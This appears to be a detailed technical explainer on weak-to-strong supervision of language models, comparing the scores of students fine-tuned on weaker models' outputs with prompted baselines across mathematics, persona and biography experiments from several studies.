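# When training on a weaker model's outputs leaves a strong model worse than prompting it

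## Weak supervisors, trained students and prompted baselines

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable language model on the outputs of a less capable one. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of general text and then on examples of the output they want, which normally come from people or a better model. In weak-to-strong supervision, the examples come from a weaker model and include its mistakes, and researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability this training brings out. On tasks that call for a written answer, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the trained model can sometimes score lower than it did with prompting alone before the training. Researchers can detect this loss only if they also measure the prompted score.

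The set-up comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI. Developers today steer their models largely through human judgement, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Future systems may produce work that nobody can check, such as a million lines of intricate code. Nobody has such a system to experiment on yet, so the paper uses a small model in place of the human overseer and a large present-day model in place of the future system.

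### How the experiment runs

The researchers start with a dataset whose correct answers they know, and split it in half. They train a small model on the first half, using the correct answers. This model is the weak supervisor, and its score on a separate test set is the weak floor. The weak supervisor then answers the questions in the second half, and the researchers keep all its answers, including the wrong ones.

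Next they train a large model, the strong student, on those answers. Naive fine-tuning is the simplest version of this step and uses every weak output unfiltered and unedited. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its test score is the strong ceiling. They also use correct answers to train the supervisor and score the tests, but never to train the student. Burns and colleagues point out that correct answers would not exist for tasks humans can't evaluate, and that they use them only for the sake of the experiment.

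The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margins varied widely. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) trained GPT-4 on the language tasks, the student typically closed about half of the gap between floor and ceiling. On reward modelling, students usually closed roughly a tenth of the gap.

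The training objective rewards a student for copying its supervisor, so it is not obvious that the student should do better. Burns and colleagues argue that pretraining has already given the large model most of what the task requires, so the weak supervisor's outputs only need to indicate which existing abilities to use. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. Prompting is therefore the natural comparison, because it also elicits existing abilities but requires no training.

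### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each training example pairs a question with a target output. For every token of the target, the training procedure computes the probability that the model assigned to it, given the question and the preceding target tokens, and then adjusts the weights to make that probability higher. In symbols, for a question x and a target of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers the loss

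L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This expression has no term for whether the target is correct. The change also stays in the model and affects its answers to every later question.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, a few worked examples come before the question, and the model continues the pattern. The prompted baseline is the model's test score under either method.

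Somebody has to write the few-shot examples, and it matters who. Burns and colleagues tried five examples with correct labels and, separately, five with labels from the weak supervisor. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, drew four examples at random from the weak supervisor's solutions, with no guarantee that any of the four was right. The resulting baselines answer different questions:

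- A zero-shot baseline contains no weak supervision at all, so a student that scores below it would have done better without the weak data.
- A few-shot baseline with weak-written examples draws on the same source as the student. The comparison then asks whether training on thousands of weak outputs beats putting four or five of them in a prompt.
- With correct examples in the prompt, the baseline has information that the student never had, and a student that falls short of it is weaker evidence against the training.

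It also matters whether the strong model is a base model, trained only to predict text, or a chat model, trained further to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned base models, and they note that base GPT-4 "does not readily follow instructions". Given a bare question, a base model may write a second question, or reason sensibly but never state a final answer, and an automatic marker will count both as failures. A base model's low zero-shot score can therefore reflect failure to follow the expected format more than lack of ability, and a few examples in the prompt may show it the format. Yang and colleagues left the zero-shot scores of their strong model, Meta's Llama2-70b, out of their main results because they were far below its few-shot scores.

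A strong base model can score below a weak chat model. On OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems, Yang and colleagues found that Llama3-70b scored 8.63% when prompted with four examples written by Llama3-8b-instruct, a much smaller chat model. Llama3-8b-instruct itself scored 11.82% with no examples in its prompt. In this literature, "strong" refers to a model's size and latent ability, which its prompted score may not reflect.

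A chat model's developer has already done much of the work to elicit its abilities, so its zero-shot score is usually harder for the student to beat than a base model's. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's chat models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini as students, with the unchanged model as a baseline in each task.

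### Fixed labels and written answers

Burns and colleagues turned all 22 of their language datasets into yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing scores 50%. They replaced the part of the network that produces words with a layer that has two outputs, one for each class. Each weak label was a pair of probabilities, such as 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. In such a task, a weak supervisor can mislead a student only by favouring the wrong class, because the labels contain no prose for the student to imitate.

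A written answer gives the strong model far more to imitate. Yang and colleagues define a weak answer in mathematics as a chain of reasoning followed by a final result. In one of their examples, Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many as Bob. The weak model misses the word "twice" and adds 10 and 5 to get 15, but the right answer is 25. Fine-tuning on that solution makes the strong model more likely to give the wrong total, and also to omit the doubling, write only one line of working, and answer two-step problems in one step. The loss given above covers all the tokens of the solution, and the final number accounts for only one or two of them. A weak solution can also reach the right number by faulty steps, and a check of final answers would let those steps into the training data.

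Chess is an intermediate case. The task is generative because the model writes its move as text, but the target is a single move, with no reasoning.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues obtained their best language results with an extra loss term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions when they conflict with the weak label. Yang and colleagues observe that this method depends on a fixed set of labels and does not extend naturally to open-ended text. Burns and colleagues also listed complicated generative tasks among the extensions still to be done, so success on yes-or-no questions is only modest evidence that a student would succeed at writing worked solutions.

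### Two ways to score the student

Let W be the weak floor, C the strong ceiling, S the student's score and P the prompted baseline. Burns and colleagues summarise an experiment by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

A PGR of 1, or 100%, means that the student matched a model trained on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor, which is what would happen if it copied the supervisor perfectly. The measure is still in use. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong training methods. It reports its results in PGR and explains a score of 0 as "no improvement at all", meaning no improvement over the weak teacher. Because the formula doesn't include P, PGR doesn't measure whether the trained model is better or worse than the same strong model when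 prompted.

The gain over prompting measures that directly:

gain over prompting = S − P.

It is in percentage points, and it is negative when training left the model worse than prompting did.

Suppose the weak floor is 30, the prompted baseline 60, the student 40 and the strong ceiling 80. PGR is (40 − 30) / (80 − 30), or +20%, which looks like a modest success. But the gain over prompting is 40 − 60, or −20 points, so prompting the strong model without this training would have given better results.

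A recovery ratio can also use the strong model's own starting point, instead of the weak floor, as its lower reference. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind for ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from a better teacher. It divides the student's improvement on its initial score by its initial distance to the teacher. In weak-to-strong work, the strong ceiling has to replace the teacher, which gives (S − P) / (C − P). For the invented student this is (40 − 60) / (80 − 60), or −100%, compared with +20% when the weak floor is the lower reference.

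The table keeps the floor at 30, the prompted baseline at 60 and the ceiling at 80, and varies only the student's score.

| Student's score | PGR (from the weak floor) | Gain over prompting | Recovery from the prompted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −10% | −35 points | −175% |
| 40 | +20% | −20 points | −100% |
| 60 | +60% | 0 points | 0% |
| 70 | +80% | +10 points | +50% |

"Negative recovery" thus has two meanings. PGR is negative when the student scores below the weak supervisor, provided the ceiling is above the floor. Recovery from the prompted baseline is negative when the student scores below what the strong model reached from a prompt, provided the ceiling is above that score. When the prompted baseline is above the weak floor, a student that scores between them (from 30 to 60 in the example) has a positive PGR but is worse than the same strong model when prompted. This happened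 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where Yang and colleagues report a floor of 25.17, a score of 29.04 for a naively fine-tuned student and 56.48 for a few-shot baseline with examples written by the weak model. When the prompted baseline is below the floor, as it was for Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a student that scores between them has a negative PGR but does better than prompting.

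A study can easily reconcile the two measures by reporting the prompted baseline on the PGR scale. In the invented example, the prompt alone recovers (60 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 60% of the gap, so a PGR of 20% is worse than prompting. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, includes a zero-shot prompting baseline, though all its tasks are yes-or-no classification.

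PGR measures whether a system can outperform the overseer that trained it. Somerstep and colleagues consider this too low a standard and hold that weak-to-strong generalization "has only truly occurred" if the student outperforms a version of the strong model that had no weak supervision. By that standard, a positive PGR is not enough to show weak-to-strong generalization without the prompted score for comparison.

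Both ratios need care because the strong ceiling is the result of one training run, not a true upper limit. Students that Yang and colleagues trained with their own method scored above the ceiling on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. In preliminary tests with Llama3-70b, they also found that few-shot prompting already brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and that updating the weights helped little or did harm. When prompting comes that close to the ceiling, the denominator C − P shrinks and the ratio becomes erratic. With a ceiling of 62 instead of 80, the invented student's 20-point loss becomes a recovery of −1,000%. If the prompted baseline exceeds the ceiling, the denominator is negative and the same loss becomes a positive percentage. The gain in points avoids both problems because it isn't divided by C − P.

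## Controlled tests on a base model: solutions to mathematics problems

The GSM8K scores above come from a larger set of experiments in which Yang and colleagues paired one strong student with three weak supervisors on two collections of mathematics problems. For each of the six combinations, they measured the weak floor, the naively fine-tuned student's score, the strong ceiling and a few-shot baseline, so both PGR and the gain over prompting can be calculated.

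### Models, data and training

The student was Llama2-70b, a base model that Meta released in 2023. The supervisors were Llama2-7b from the same family, Gemma-2b from Google, and Mistral-7b from Mistral AI. The number before the "b" in each name is the model's approximate number of weights in billions.

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, each with a worked solution, and 1,319 test problems. Yang and colleagues split the training problems in half and added similar problems from an earlier project to bring each half to 7,000. For MATH, they set aside 500 problems as a test and split the other 12,000 equally. They then followed the design of Burns and colleagues, with worked solutions in place of labels, training the supervisors on the first half of each dataset and the student and the ceiling model on the second.

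They updated all the weights of the supervisors, but for the much larger student they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper form of fine-tuning. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix M unchanged and adds a correction to it:

M′ = M + BA.

If M is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is much smaller than d. Training adjusts only the entries of A and B. With d = 8,192 and r = 8, that means 131,072 numbers instead of about 67 million. Although the correction has few adjustable numbers, the model applies it to every token it reads or writes, so the correction can still change the answers a great deal.

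Training ran for two epochs on the GSM8K solutions and three on the MATH solutions, in batches of eight, or about 1,750 and 2,250 updates. The ceiling model, trained on correct solutions, also used LoRA, and it scored well above every few-shot baseline on both datasets in the main results. If LoRA itself had damaged Llama2-70b, the ceiling model should have suffered too, so the losses described below have to do with what the weak supervisors wrote.

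### GSM8K with Gemma-2b as supervisor

Without examples in the prompt, Llama2-70b scored 12.36% on GSM8K when given only the question and 18.35% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". In both cases, a second prompt, "The answer is", followed the model's working to get a final number, so the low scores are not simply due to the marker failing to find answers.

Putting four randomly drawn Gemma-2b solutions in the prompt tripled Llama2-70b's score, to 56.48%, even though Gemma-2b itself scored only 25.17% on the test. Most likely, Llama2-70b could already do much of the mathematics, and the examples showed it what kind of text to produce. A more carefully selected set of four raised the score to 64.06%. Yang and colleagues point out that selecting good examples is hard in a weak-to-strong setting, so the randomly drawn examples are the fairer baseline.

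After naive fine-tuning on all 7,000 of Gemma-2b's solutions, Llama2-70b scored 29.04%, which is 3.87 points above its supervisor and 27.44 points below the few-shot baseline. It solved about 383 of the 1,319 questions, compared with about 745 with few-shot prompting.

The reported PGR is +8.27%. Rearranging the definition gives the strong ceiling that this figure implies:

C = W + (S − W) / PGR = 25.17 + 3.87 / 0.0827 ≈ 72.

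The plotted ceiling is 71.95, which agrees. Measured from the few-shot baseline instead of the weak floor, the recovery is

(29.04 − 56.48) / (71.95 − 56.48) = −27.44 / 15.47 ≈ −177%.

Training on correct solutions would have raised the prompted score by about 15 points, while training on Gemma-2b's solutions lowered it by about 27. With the selected examples as the baseline, the ratio becomes −444%, because the prompted score is only 8 points below the ceiling. The loss in points changes much less, from 27 to 35.

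The zero-shot baseline is also a defensible comparison, and naive fine-tuning beat its 18.35% by almost 11 points, so these results do not show that Llama2-70b would have been better off without weak data. But anyone who has 7,000 weak solutions to train on can also put four of them in a prompt. The practical choice is between two uses of the same supervisor, and here prompting worked far better and required no training.

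### The six pairs together

Each few-shot score in this table comes from prompts with four randomly drawn solutions by that row's supervisor. The strong ceiling is 71.95 on GSM8K and 17.80 on MATH.

| Problems | Supervisor | Weak floor | Few-shot baseline | Student | PGR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 59.06 | 42.38 | +22.47% | −16.68 points |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 56.48 | 29.04 | +8.27% | −27.44 points |
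| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.56 | 61.33 | +14.63% | −0.23 points |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 4.40 | 11.40 | 5.80 | +10.45% | −5.60 points |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 11.60 | 12.60 | 10.00 | −25.81% | −2.60 points |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 13.60 | 11.80 | 14.40 | +19.05% | +2.60 points |

PGR is positive for five of the six pairs, but the gain over prompting is negative for five. The two measures also rank the pairs differently. Llama2-7b on GSM8K has the highest PGR in the table but falls short of prompting by the second-largest margin.

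The few-shot baseline hardly depends on which model wrote the examples. On GSM8K, the supervisors' own scores range over 34 points, from Gemma-2b to Mistral-7b, but the few-shot scores range over only 5. The trained students range over 32 points, in the same order as their supervisors. The pattern on MATH is the same on a smaller scale, with each student within 2 points of its supervisor and the three few-shot scores within 1.2 points of one another. With a few weak examples in the prompt, the strong model's accuracy seems to have still depended mainly on its own ability, whereas thousands of updates towards weak solutions brought its accuracy close to the supervisor's.

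This explains the sign of the last column. Where the supervisor scored below the prompted strong model, naive fine-tuning lowered the strong model's score. Mistral-7b on MATH was the only supervisor in the table to outscore the prompted model, and only its student gained. For Mistral-7b on GSM8K, where the supervisor and the prompted model scored about the same, training made almost no difference.

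Llama2-70b scored 10.0% on MATH when supervised by Gemma-2b, which itself scored 11.6%. Yang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that naive fine-tuning falls short on hard reasoning. The fine-tuned model also scored below the few-shot baseline of 12.6%, but above Llama2-70b's zero-shot scores of 7.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 6.4% without it. Only the student that Llama2-7b supervised on MATH scored below both zero-shot figures, at 5.8%, and its PGR was positive.

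Yang and colleagues also trained students on filtered subsets of the weak solutions, which reduced the losses on GSM8K. They developed a two-stage method that improved on naive fine-tuning.

### OlympicArena, where training beat prompting

The team's experiment on OlympicArena had the opposite result. They used its English questions, which span several disciplines, and left out code generation and questions that need an expert to mark. Llama3-8b-instruct, without further tuning, supervised Llama3-70b.

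After naive fine-tuning on all 6,020 of the supervisor's solutions, the student scored 12.46%, which is 3.83 points above the few-shot baseline (8.63%) and also above the supervisor (11.82%). PGR cannot be calculated here because the training questions came without solutions, so there was no strong ceiling.

The result fits the pattern in the six mathematics pairs. The supervisor outscored the prompted strong model, and the student ended up close to the supervisor. The supervisor's answers may have taught the base model how to respond to an exam question, which the four examples in the prompt had evidently failed to do. But the test has only 313 questions, of which the prompted model answered roughly 27 correctly, the supervisor 37 and the student 39. The student's lead of 12 questions over the prompted model is some evidence of a real improvement, but its lead of two over the supervisor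 could easily be chance.

Yang and colleagues turned to OlympicArena because fine-tuning Llama3-70b had brought little benefit or some harm in their preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH. They attribute this to unstable training. If they are right, correct solutions could have done similar harm, so the result is not evidence against weak data in particular. It does suggest that prompting a stronger base model is a hard baseline to beat.

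### How far the scores can be trusted

Small differences on the MATH test mean little. A model whose true accuracy is 10% will typically score between about 8.7% and 11.3% on a sample of 500 problems. If the scores of two such models are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2 points. The gap between Gemma-2b and its student is 1.6 points, or eight questions, so the best-known negative PGR in the study could well be noise. So could the 2.6-point loss with Gemma-2b and the 2.6-point gain with Mistral-7b. Because all the models were tested on the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more sensitive, but it can't be made from overall accuracies alone. Llama2-7b's 5.6-point loss on MATH is more than three standard errors and is hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

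On GSM8K the standard error of a difference is a little under 2 points. The loss with Mistral-7b is three questions, which is effectively zero. The losses with Gemma-2b and Llama2-7b are many times the standard error. They are also larger than the effect of changing the few-shot examples, which moved the score by 7.6 points in the one case the researchers tested. If the original examples had inflated the few-shot score by that much, the student trained on Gemma-2b's outputs would still be about 20 points behind few-shot prompting, and the one trained on Llama2-7b's about 9.

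These calculations account for the sampling of test questions but not for variation between training runs, and the scores have no error bars from repeated runs. Two passes through noisy solutions might also be too many, and a student that stopped earlier might have copied less. Even so, the two large losses on GSM8K and the smaller one with Llama2-7b on MATH are good evidence that naive fine-tuning can leave a base model much worse than prompting it would.

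It is unclear how often this happens, because one team obtained all six results with a single student model from 2023, in a single subject. On MATH, Llama2-70b reached only 17.8% even after training on correct solutions, so most of the problems were too hard for every model in the experiment. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much smaller model from 2024, scores 60.2% on the same 500 problems with no examples in the prompt.

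### Tests with newer models

That zero-shot score comes from the closest repeat with newer models. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on solutions by smaller Qwen2.5 models. An important change was that the supervisors, unlike the students, had already been through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. The supervisors therefore wrote long, orderly chains of reasoning, and some were better at mathematics than the larger models they supervised.

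The table gives results on the 500-problem MATH test, with naive fine-tuning on all the supervisor's solutions.

| Student | Supervisor's size | Weak floor | Zero-shot baseline | Trained student | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | −8.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | +11.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | +8.0 points |
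| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | +23.2 points |

The 0.5B supervisor was the only one far below its student's prompted score, and the only one whose solutions lowered that score. Yuan and colleagues report this pair's recovery as +41.25%, using a measure with the same form as PGR and a reinforcement-learned version of the student as the ceiling, at 80.2%. Measured from the student's zero-shot score, the recovery is (52.0 − 60.2) / (80.2 − 60.2), or −41%. Because that baseline is zero-shot, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse on this test after the weak training than with no weak data at all, which none of the GSM8K results showed.

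The same student's score also fell on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 25.63% to 16.30%. But training on a much weaker supervisor's outputs does not always lower the student's score. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, it rose from 13.60% to 26.84%, even though the 0.5B supervisor scored only 9.93%.

The 1.5B results depart further from the Llama2 pattern. That supervisor was slightly worse than each of the two students in the table, yet the students gained 8 and 11 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to the structure of the supervisor's reasoning, which they think matters more than whether its answers are correct. Zero-shot prompting can also understate a base model's ability, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.14%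 zero-shot, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on the 1.5B supervisor's solutions it scored 31.82%, probably in part because it gave more answers in the expected form. A few-shot baseline would have shown how much of the rise came from this. The paper's headline claim, that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning, refers to a version that keeps only solutions with correct final answers.

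*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied naive fine-tuning to two larger base models, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B, on the question sets that Yang's team built. The supervisors were smaller chat models from the same families. PGR was always positive, at 7.19% for Llama and 51.39% for DeepSeek on GSM8K, and 36.17% and 65.85% respectively on MATH. The GSM8K accuracies and PGRs imply that the Llama student, at 75.20%, scored only about 0.4 points above its supervisor, while the DeepSeek student, at 62.39%, scored about 14 points above its own. The paper's main comparisons use accuracy and PGR, which do not show whether either base model could have done as well from a prompt. That doubt is substantial for Llama 3 70B, given the preliminary tests by Yang and colleagues.

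A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one without supplying any text to imitate. *SwS* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that generates new problems in the areas where a model is weak. In one experiment, the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, supplied only the reference answers. The student was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already had some training and generally outscored the teacher. It wrote its own solutions and improved further. However, the method discarded problems on which student and teacher consistently disagreed, so the improvement cannot be credited only to avoiding imitation.

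## Controlled tests on chat models: personas, biographies and mathematics

Chat models are already trained to answer questions, so a gain in format is less likely to hide a loss of accuracy after weak training. Somerstep and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models in 2024. The weak supervisors were Falcon-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights. The baseline throughout is the student before weak training, prompted without examples (zero-shot).

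The team trained both students, whose weights are private, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They used no validation data (held-out examples that show during training whether a model has started to get worse).

### Learning to talk like a pirate

In the persona task, the student is trained to talk like a pirate using answers from small, weak models. The researchers took the first 100 questions from Dolly, a public set of questions and instructions, and told each weak model to answer them only as a pirate would. The student then trained on the questions and answers. In both training and testing, its system prompt, the instruction that comes before each question, said only that it was an AI assistant whose task was to respond to questions or instructions. Any pirate talk in the test therefore had to come from the training data.

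The weak models' answers were generally in character but often wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered John Wayne, with a pirate greeting and a wink. The correct answer is Paul Newman. The instruction to stay in character even without knowing the answer may have encouraged the models to guess.

The team used 100-question versions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests to an assistant. GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, graded each answer ten times, with separate scores from 1 to 10 for content and style, and the team averaged the results.

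Separate scores for style and content distinguish what the student learned from the weak model from what it lost. An answer can sound like a pirate and still be right, so a student could gain full marks for style without losing any for content. The untouched model has no reason to talk like a pirate and should score badly on style, but its content score shows what it could do before the training. A single overall rating could hide a loss in content. If the untouched model scores 9 for content and 1 for style, and the trained student scores 5 and 8, the average rises from 5 to 6.5 even though the content is much worse.

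In one example of this pattern, GPT-3.5-Turbo, after training on Falcon's answers, was asked "How do porcupines attack?" It greeted the user as a pirate, falsely claimed that porcupines shoot their quills at enemies, and pretended to fire some at the user. The judge gave the answer 8.25 for style and 3.15 for content.

In another example, the original GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked for words that rhyme with "instruct" and offered "conduct", "construct", "destruct" and others. After training on Falcon's answers, it replied, "I'll be instructin' ye to come up with words that rhyme", and gave no rhymes. It used "instruct" as a verb and told the user to do the task. False statements about film actors would not teach a model to do this. The reply has the same form as Falcon's answer about Billy the Kid: a greeting, one sentence that echoes the question, and a wink. The student seems to have copied that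 form without doing the task, though this is a single example that the researchers selected.

Across the whole test, the naively fine-tuned models had substantially lower content scores than the untouched ones. The loss grew as the quality of the weak answers fell, which suggests that the weak text caused it, not fine-tuning as such. A control supports this explanation, because a student trained on pirate answers that the strong model had rewritten scored about as well on content as the untouched model, or better. About 100 weak answers were enough to cause the loss, compared with thousands in the Llama2-70b experiments.

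*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) repeats the persona test with GPT-4o-mini as the student and supervisors from the same four families. Training on the weak answers again reduced the content score. The repeat uses the same question sources and the same two measures, so it confirms the result but doesn't test it in a new setting.

### What the content score measures

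Somerstep and colleagues treat the content score as a measure of accuracy, but the judge's instructions also list helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. A short answer can therefore lose marks even if it is entirely true. Falcon's printed answer is a couple of sentences long, and a student that learned to write equally short answers would get a lower content score without having lost any knowledge.

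The judge, GPT-4o, may also score prose higher when it resembles its own. The untouched students come from the same company and probably write more like GPT-4o than a student trained on Falcon's answers does. The control with rewritten answers rules out the possibility that the judge simply marks down pirate talk, but it doesn't rule out this bias, because a GPT model wrote those answers too.

Repeating each grading ten times reduces the judge's random variation, but not its bias or the sampling error from having few questions. If content scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 across questions, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.25. The difference between two models' averages then has a standard error of about 0.35, if their scores are independent. A fall of a few tenths could therefore be chance, but a fall of well over a point would be hard to explain that way. Differences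 between training runs add uncertainty, but the loss appeared with several supervisors and on both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

In a related task, the weak models explained scientific topics by analogy in fewer than five sentences. The judge graded accuracy and the use of analogies separately, each from 0 to 10, so the length of an answer should have mattered less to the accuracy grade than it did in the persona task. Llama-2 compared the principle of least action to a river flowing down a mountain and claimed that a physical system evolves so as to minimise its total energy. The principle concerns action, a quantity added up over the whole motion, rather than total energy. The researchers present the result as another case in which naive fine-tuning taught the style but made the content worse.

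### Biographies with deliberate errors

In the biography task, the researchers wanted the student to write about women more often in male-dominated jobs. They listed 52 such jobs, including engineer and physicist, and had a GPT model write a short biography of a famous woman in each. They then had the model insert factual errors into each biography but keep the name. One appendix lists GPT-4o as the model that did this, and another lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one altered biography, the American astronomer Vera Rubin becomes a French botanist who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

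The students trained on these texts, each given as the answer to a request for a biography of a famous person in a particular job. To test accuracy, the researchers asked for biographies of the same 52 women and had GPT-4o grade each biography from 0 to 10. To test representation, they asked for a short story about a person in each job and counted the stories about women.

| Student | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Change | Stories about women, before | Stories about women, after |
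|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.97 | 7.80 | −1.17 | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.76 | 6.81 | −1.95 | 92% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini lost more accuracy and had less to gain, because it already wrote about women in about 48 of the 52 stories. The false statements in the texts probably caused the loss, since the students' accuracy stayed at about its starting level when they trained on biographies they had first been able to correct. Chance is unlikely to explain the losses. If the standard deviation across the 52 biographies were 2, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.4, and the two losses are roughly three and five times that.

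However, no weak model wrote these texts, and deliberate errors only roughly simulate weak supervision. A small model tends to get well-known facts right and obscure ones wrong, whereas the altered biographies contradict even the most basic facts about a person. The simulation does make clumsy prose an unlikely reason for the fall in accuracy, because a GPT model wrote the false biographies and they were probably about as fluent as the student's own writing.

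It is less clear how far the damage spread, because the accuracy test here asked about the women in the training data, whereas the persona test used new questions. A student could therefore have lost marks just by repeating false statements it had memorised. The averages of 7.80 and 6.81 suggest that neither student repeated them wholesale, unless the judge was lenient, which is possible because its instructions included no reference biography to check against.

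A sample printed in the paper makes it less likely that the fine-tuned student was only repeating errors from the altered text. Judith Love Cohen was an aerospace engineer who worked on a guidance system for the Apollo lunar module. The altered text calls her a marine biologist, but the student described her as a computer scientist known for work on artificial intelligence and robotics. The untouched model might have made the same mistake, but the paper doesn't print its biography of her for comparison.

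### A one-line instruction as the baseline

GPT-3.5-Turbo can talk like a pirate when asked to. Somerstep and colleagues report scores for the original model and the trained students, but their test prompts don't ask either for a style. The original model's content score is still a sound baseline for how much training lowered content scores, but its style score is a poor baseline for how much training improved style, because nobody had asked it for any.

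The experiment's purpose explains the omission. The persona represents behaviour that people want from a more capable model but may be unable to describe to it, so all the information about the persona has to come from the weak answers. But the researchers could describe this persona, since they instructed the weak models to talk like a pirate. The biography task has the same omission. The researchers obtained its original texts by asking for a famous woman in each job, and could have given the students the same request.

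Even if nobody could describe the behaviour, a few of the weak model's answers in the prompt might be enough to elicit it. The paper gives an example but no score. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, without fine-tuning, was given the weak model's pirate answers to other questions, it answered the question about Billy the Kid in character and correctly named Paul Newman. The researchers used this kind of prompt, with five examples, to produce better training data. They could also have scored it on the test questions as a few-shot baseline with examples written by the weak model, like the one Yang and colleagues used for Llama2-70b. If most answers were as good as the Billy the Kid one, that baseline would beat naive fine-tuning on content and come close to it on style.

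### Mathematics with the same weak solutions

In mathematics, the chat model without fine-tuning is a natural baseline because the only aim is to get more answers right. Somerstep and colleagues trained both students on the weak-model solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems that Yang and colleagues had used to train Llama2-70b.

Naive fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with any of the three supervisors on either dataset, and often reduced it substantially. Llama2-70b had improved slightly on MATH with Mistral-7b, the only supervisor that scored above Llama2-70b's few-shot baseline there. GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, very probably started well above Mistral-7b's level.

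GPT-4o-mini's results were less clear-cut. Fine-tuning on solutions that the strong model had rewritten worked better than naive fine-tuning on the original weak ones, but it brought only limited gains over the untouched model. Naive fine-tuning therefore brought an even smaller gain at best, and it may have done harm. GPT-4o-mini may have gained little because it was already good at such problems. In the biography task, however, it lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a more capable student is not always safer.

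GPT-4o graded the mathematics solutions against an answer key, so these scores depend less on its judgement than the persona scores do. It gave 1 point if both the reasoning and the final answer matched the key, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than checking only the final number, as the Llama2-70b study did, so the accuracies in the two studies are not directly comparable. The rule might also penalise a correct solution that uses a different method from the key. That would probably hurt the untouched model more than the trained student, because the weak supervisors had learned from the datasets' own solutions and passed on some of their style. If so, the true loss in accuracy was larger than the measured one.

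The study didn't run the same training on the datasets' correct solutions, so it has no strong ceiling for comparison. The rewritten solutions partly fill this gap. Training on them improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's mathematics, so OpenAI's fine-tuning service could raise the score when the training text was good enough.

The amount of training was probably modest, since all the work with the GPT models over the whole project cost about $160 and covered two students, several supervisors and four kinds of task. With so little training, a student's accuracy could depend noticeably on which examples it saw, and the team would have needed several runs per supervisor to measure this. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to improve in any of six combinations is therefore better evidence than the size of any one drop in accuracy.

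### Chat models in later studies

Two later studies use chat models from other developers and give their starting scores for comparison. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) includes a test with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu3-8B as students. The supervisor was Qwen3-4B, which has half as many weights as either student. Its answers came from a dataset that pairs each one with an answer by the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B and marks the 4B model's answer as better.

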